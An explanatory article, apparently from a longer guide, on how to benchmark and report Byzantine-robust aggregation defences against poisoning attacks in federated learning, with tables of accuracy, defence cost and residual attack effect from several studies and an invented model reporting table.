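Averaging over attacks also gives weak attacks as much influence as strong ones. One of FLPoison's attacks, ALIE ("A Little Is Enough"), shifts every parameter slightly away from the honest clients' mean $\mu_i$, in units of their standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$\Delta'_i = \mu_i - z\,\sigma_i .$$

The attackers choose the largest $z$ that satisfies

$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n - \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor}{n - m},$$

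where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $n$ the number of clients and $m$ the number of attackers. With 4 attackers among 20 clients, as in the federated-averaging tests on CIFAR-10, the right-hand side is 9/16 and $z$ is only about 0.16. On similar clients, accuracy under this attack averaged 74.9% over the defences, about the same as with no attack. Random Gaussian updates brought it down to 53.8%. Yet on MNIST with FedSGD and uneven data, ALIE cut average accuracy from 93.7% to 31.6%. Zhang and colleagues also blame the small value of $z$ for the weak results on CIFAR-10, and recommend tuning it by hand.

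In a very small federation, the formula can produce no attack. With two attackers among six clients, the right-hand side is exactly one half, so $z$ is zero and the attackers send the honest average. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of federations of four to six hospitals, tests both the standard formula and a version with $z$ fixed at 1. Including the fixed version is a sensible precaution, because any defence would look perfect against attackers who send the honest average.

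### A complete set of runs

*Fed-Credit* (2024) includes all four runs for several well-known defences in its main results, on MNIST with similar clients. The weak attack below is "pairwise" label flipping by one client. In the strong attack, three clients send models filled with a constant value.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 97.63% | 97.51% | 67.38% |
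| Coordinate-wise median | 97.64% | 97.59% | 97.04% |
| Trimmed mean | 97.59% | 97.52% | 71.97% |
| Multi-Krum | 96.33% | 96.39% | 96.29% |
| Krum | 95.64% | 94.88% | 95.17% |
| FLTrust | 86.85% | 87.64% | 85.79% |

The first row gives $U$ and two values of $P$, and the other rows give $U_D$ and two values of $P_D$. The undefended drop is 0.12 points for the weak attack and 30.25 for the strong one. The defences score as follows, in points:

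| Defence | Defence cost | Residual effect, weak | Total drop, weak | Residual effect, strong | Total drop, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 25.62 | 25.66 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.30 | −0.06 | 1.24 | 0.04 | 1.34 |
| Krum | 1.99 | 0.76 | 2.75 | 0.47 | 2.46 |
| FLTrust | 10.78 | −0.79 | 9.99 | 1.06 | 11.84 |

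The trimmed mean ranks second under the weak attack and last under the strong one. The weak attack fails the strength check, because plain averaging would have ranked third under it. The total accuracy drops under the weak attack are little more than the clean accuracy drops that the defences cause, plus some noise.

The trimmed mean may have collapsed because of its settings. It kept 97.49% accuracy with one client sending constant values, but only 88.34% with two and 71.97% with three. We would expect this pattern if the server trimmed only one value at each end. In that case, the result is evidence of what happens when a server underestimates the number of attackers, and trimming three values instead of one might have worked well.

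Nearly all of the accuracy drop with Multi-Krum and FLTrust comes from the defences themselves. FLTrust is worth using here only against a fairly strong attack. With one client sending constant values, it was less accurate than plain averaging (86.53% versus 90.18%), but with two it was more accurate (86.58% versus 83.09%).

An attack can do more damage to an undefended model without being harder to defend against. When three clients reversed the signs of their updates, accuracy under plain averaging fell to 11.35%, far below the 67.38% in the table. The trimmed mean finished at 72.01%, almost the same as with constant values, and the median finished at 97.33%.

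The median looks like the clear choice, but only for this problem. Khan and colleagues would object that MNIST is too easy, and because the clients are similar, the test doesn't expose the median's worst weakness, the loss of rare classes. The small differences also mean little. If the test set was the standard 10,000 images, the difference between two accuracies near 97% has a standard error of about 0.2 points. Fed-Credit's own defence, which weights clients by credibility, had a total drop of 0.56 points under the strong attack, which is too close to the median's 0.59 to show that it is better.

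These figures can't reliably fill the gaps in FLPoison, even though both studies tested FLTrust on MNIST with similar clients. FLTrust averaged 95.4% in FLPoison's FedSGD runs, most of them under attack. Taking 86.85% as its unattacked accuracy would give a residual effect of −8.6 points, which would imply that being attacked greatly improved the model. The two servers probably held different reference data. Zhang and colleagues gave their server data with the same distribution as the clients'.

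### The same drop in four different situations

Krum's results in *Lightweight and Robust Federated Data Valuation* (2025) show why the total accuracy drop should be reported with its components. The study adds two levels of noise to clients' gradients, on Fashion-MNIST and on a harder dataset.

| Measure | Harder data, low noise | Harder data, high noise | Fashion-MNIST, low noise | Fashion-MNIST, high noise |
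|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no noise ($U$) | 62.5% | 62.5% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Krum, no noise ($U_D$) | 47.4% | 47.4% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Plain averaging, noise ($P$) | 56.7% | 40.2% | 85.0% | 79.4% |
| Krum, noise ($P_D$) | 47.4% | 48.0% | 74.6% | 73.6% |
| Defence cost (points) | 15.2 | 15.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Residual effect (points) | 0.0 | −0.6 | 10.3 | 11.3 |
| Total drop (points) | 15.2 | 14.5 | 14.7 | 15.7 |

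The total drop is about 15 points in every column, but Krum beats plain averaging only in the second column. On the harder data, Krum loses 15 points without any noise and no more when noise is added, so it is worth using there only when noise is high. On Fashion-MNIST, most of the drop comes from the noise, which lowers Krum's accuracy more than plain averaging's. In the study's harshest Fashion-MNIST test, Krum reached 56.3% (±3.3 points) and plain averaging reached 80.0%.

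Krum's ranking in other studies depends just as much on the attack. In *Secure and Private Federated Learning* (2025), several versions of Krum beat plain averaging under the other attacks shown, but failed on MNIST when attackers relabelled 0 as 9, 1 as 8 and so on, an attack under which plain averaging still worked. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* found that Krum was the only rule to withstand two of four clients attacking together, while the median and the trimmed mean did no better than no defence. Krum's guarantee does not cover that many attackers, so its success against this attack does not mean it would withstand others.

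### Columns the benchmarks lack

Neither FLPoison's tables nor Fed-Credit's main results show how much accuracy varies between random seeds, so a reader cannot tell whether a narrow lead would reappear in a second run. Narrow leads in either benchmark are better treated as hypotheses to test than as a guide to choosing a defence.

Even three seeds may be too few. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), which tests backdoor defences for models that detect network intrusions, began with a three-seed pilot in which the defences appeared to differ greatly and significantly on one dataset. That difference did not hold with six seeds. On another test, the attack success rate against one defence rose from 36% to 48% with the extra seeds. A benchmark with thousands of combinations can hardly run each one six times, but it could do so for the few that decide its rankings.

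Another gap is the lack of adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested. The attacks in the Fed-Credit comparison use constants, noise, reversed updates or wrong labels, and none is adaptive. FLPoison includes the Fang attack, which can be tailored to a rule, but Zhang and colleagues describe the version aimed at Krum. In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, the trimmed mean had an error rate of 8% both without an attack and under Gaussian noise, but 42% under an attack designed against trimming. A benchmark using only Gaussian noise would have measured a residual effect of zero instead of 34 points.

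A comparison also needs to test more than one share of attackers. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of attackers on MNIST from 5 of 50 clients to 24 of 50, Krum's average accuracy against untargeted attacks fell by about 35%, and FLTrust's by about 1%. The test with 24 attackers breaks the conditions of Krum's guarantee, but the result is still a useful warning for an operator who doesn't know how many attackers to expect.

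In a small federation, it also matters which clients attack. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* tests each of six hospitals as the sole attacker, then all 15 possible pairs. Picking attackers at random would mix the effect of which hospitals attack with ordinary variation between seeds. The study also reports the score of the worst-off honest hospital. Some hospitals have no cases of the rarer skin diseases, so it scores each hospital only on classes with at least five test images there. This keeps one or two photos from deciding a hospital's score, but it leaves out the rarest diseases, where a robust rule may do the most harm.

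Neither FLPoison's tables nor Fed-Credit's main results include detection rates or discard counts. Without them, readers can't tell how much of Multi-Krum's 1.3-point drop in clean accuracy comes from using fewer updates and how much from discarding the wrong clients.

### A model reporting table

The table below gives invented figures for one defence, a filter that rejects whole clients. All 100 clients take part in every round, and 10 of them are malicious in the attacked runs. Each figure is measured over the last ten rounds and averaged over ten paired seeds, with the same defence settings throughout. Plain averaging on the 90 honest clients alone reaches 89.6% accuracy.

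| Condition | Plain averaging | Defence | Clean accuracy drop, 95% interval | Attackers flagged | Honest clients flagged | Discarded per round | Largest drop for an honest client | Attack success, undefended / defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.0% | 88.8% | 1.2 ± 0.3 | – | 5% | 5.0 | 9 | – |
| Label flipping | 88.9% | 88.3% | 1.7 ± 0.4 | 60% | 5% | 10.5 | 10 | – |
| Attack tailored to the filter | 61.0% | 84.5% | 5.5 ± 0.8 | 40% | 12% | 14.8 | 16 | – |
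| Backdoor | 89.9% | 88.6% | 1.4 ± 0.3 | 50% | 5% | 9.5 | 9 | 92% / 35% |

- The condition column should name each attack and its settings, and it should include at least one attack tailored to the defence.
- The plain averaging column gives $U$ in the first row and $P$ below it, so label flipping, which removes only 1.1 points, is too weak to show much about the filter.
- The defence column gives $U_D$ and then $P_D$, and a value below plain averaging in the same row, as under label flipping, means the operator would have had a more accurate model without the defence.
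- The drop compares each defended run with the 90.0% in the first row, so under the tailored attack 1.2 of the 5.5 points are defence cost and 4.3 are residual attack effect.
- The share of attackers flagged shows how many the filter caught, and the accuracy beside it shows how much harm the others did.
- The share of honest clients flagged should stay close to its value in the first row, and a rise such as the one from 5% to 12% means the attack is turning the filter against honest clients.
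- The discard count gives an operator a level to watch for, and a rise from 5.0 to 14.8 clients a round would be a reason to investigate.
- The largest drop for an honest client, in points against the same client's accuracy at $U$, shows whether a small average loss falls mainly on one participant.
- The last column matters only for backdoors, where a drop of 1.4 points would look reassuring if the attack did not still succeed 35% of the time.
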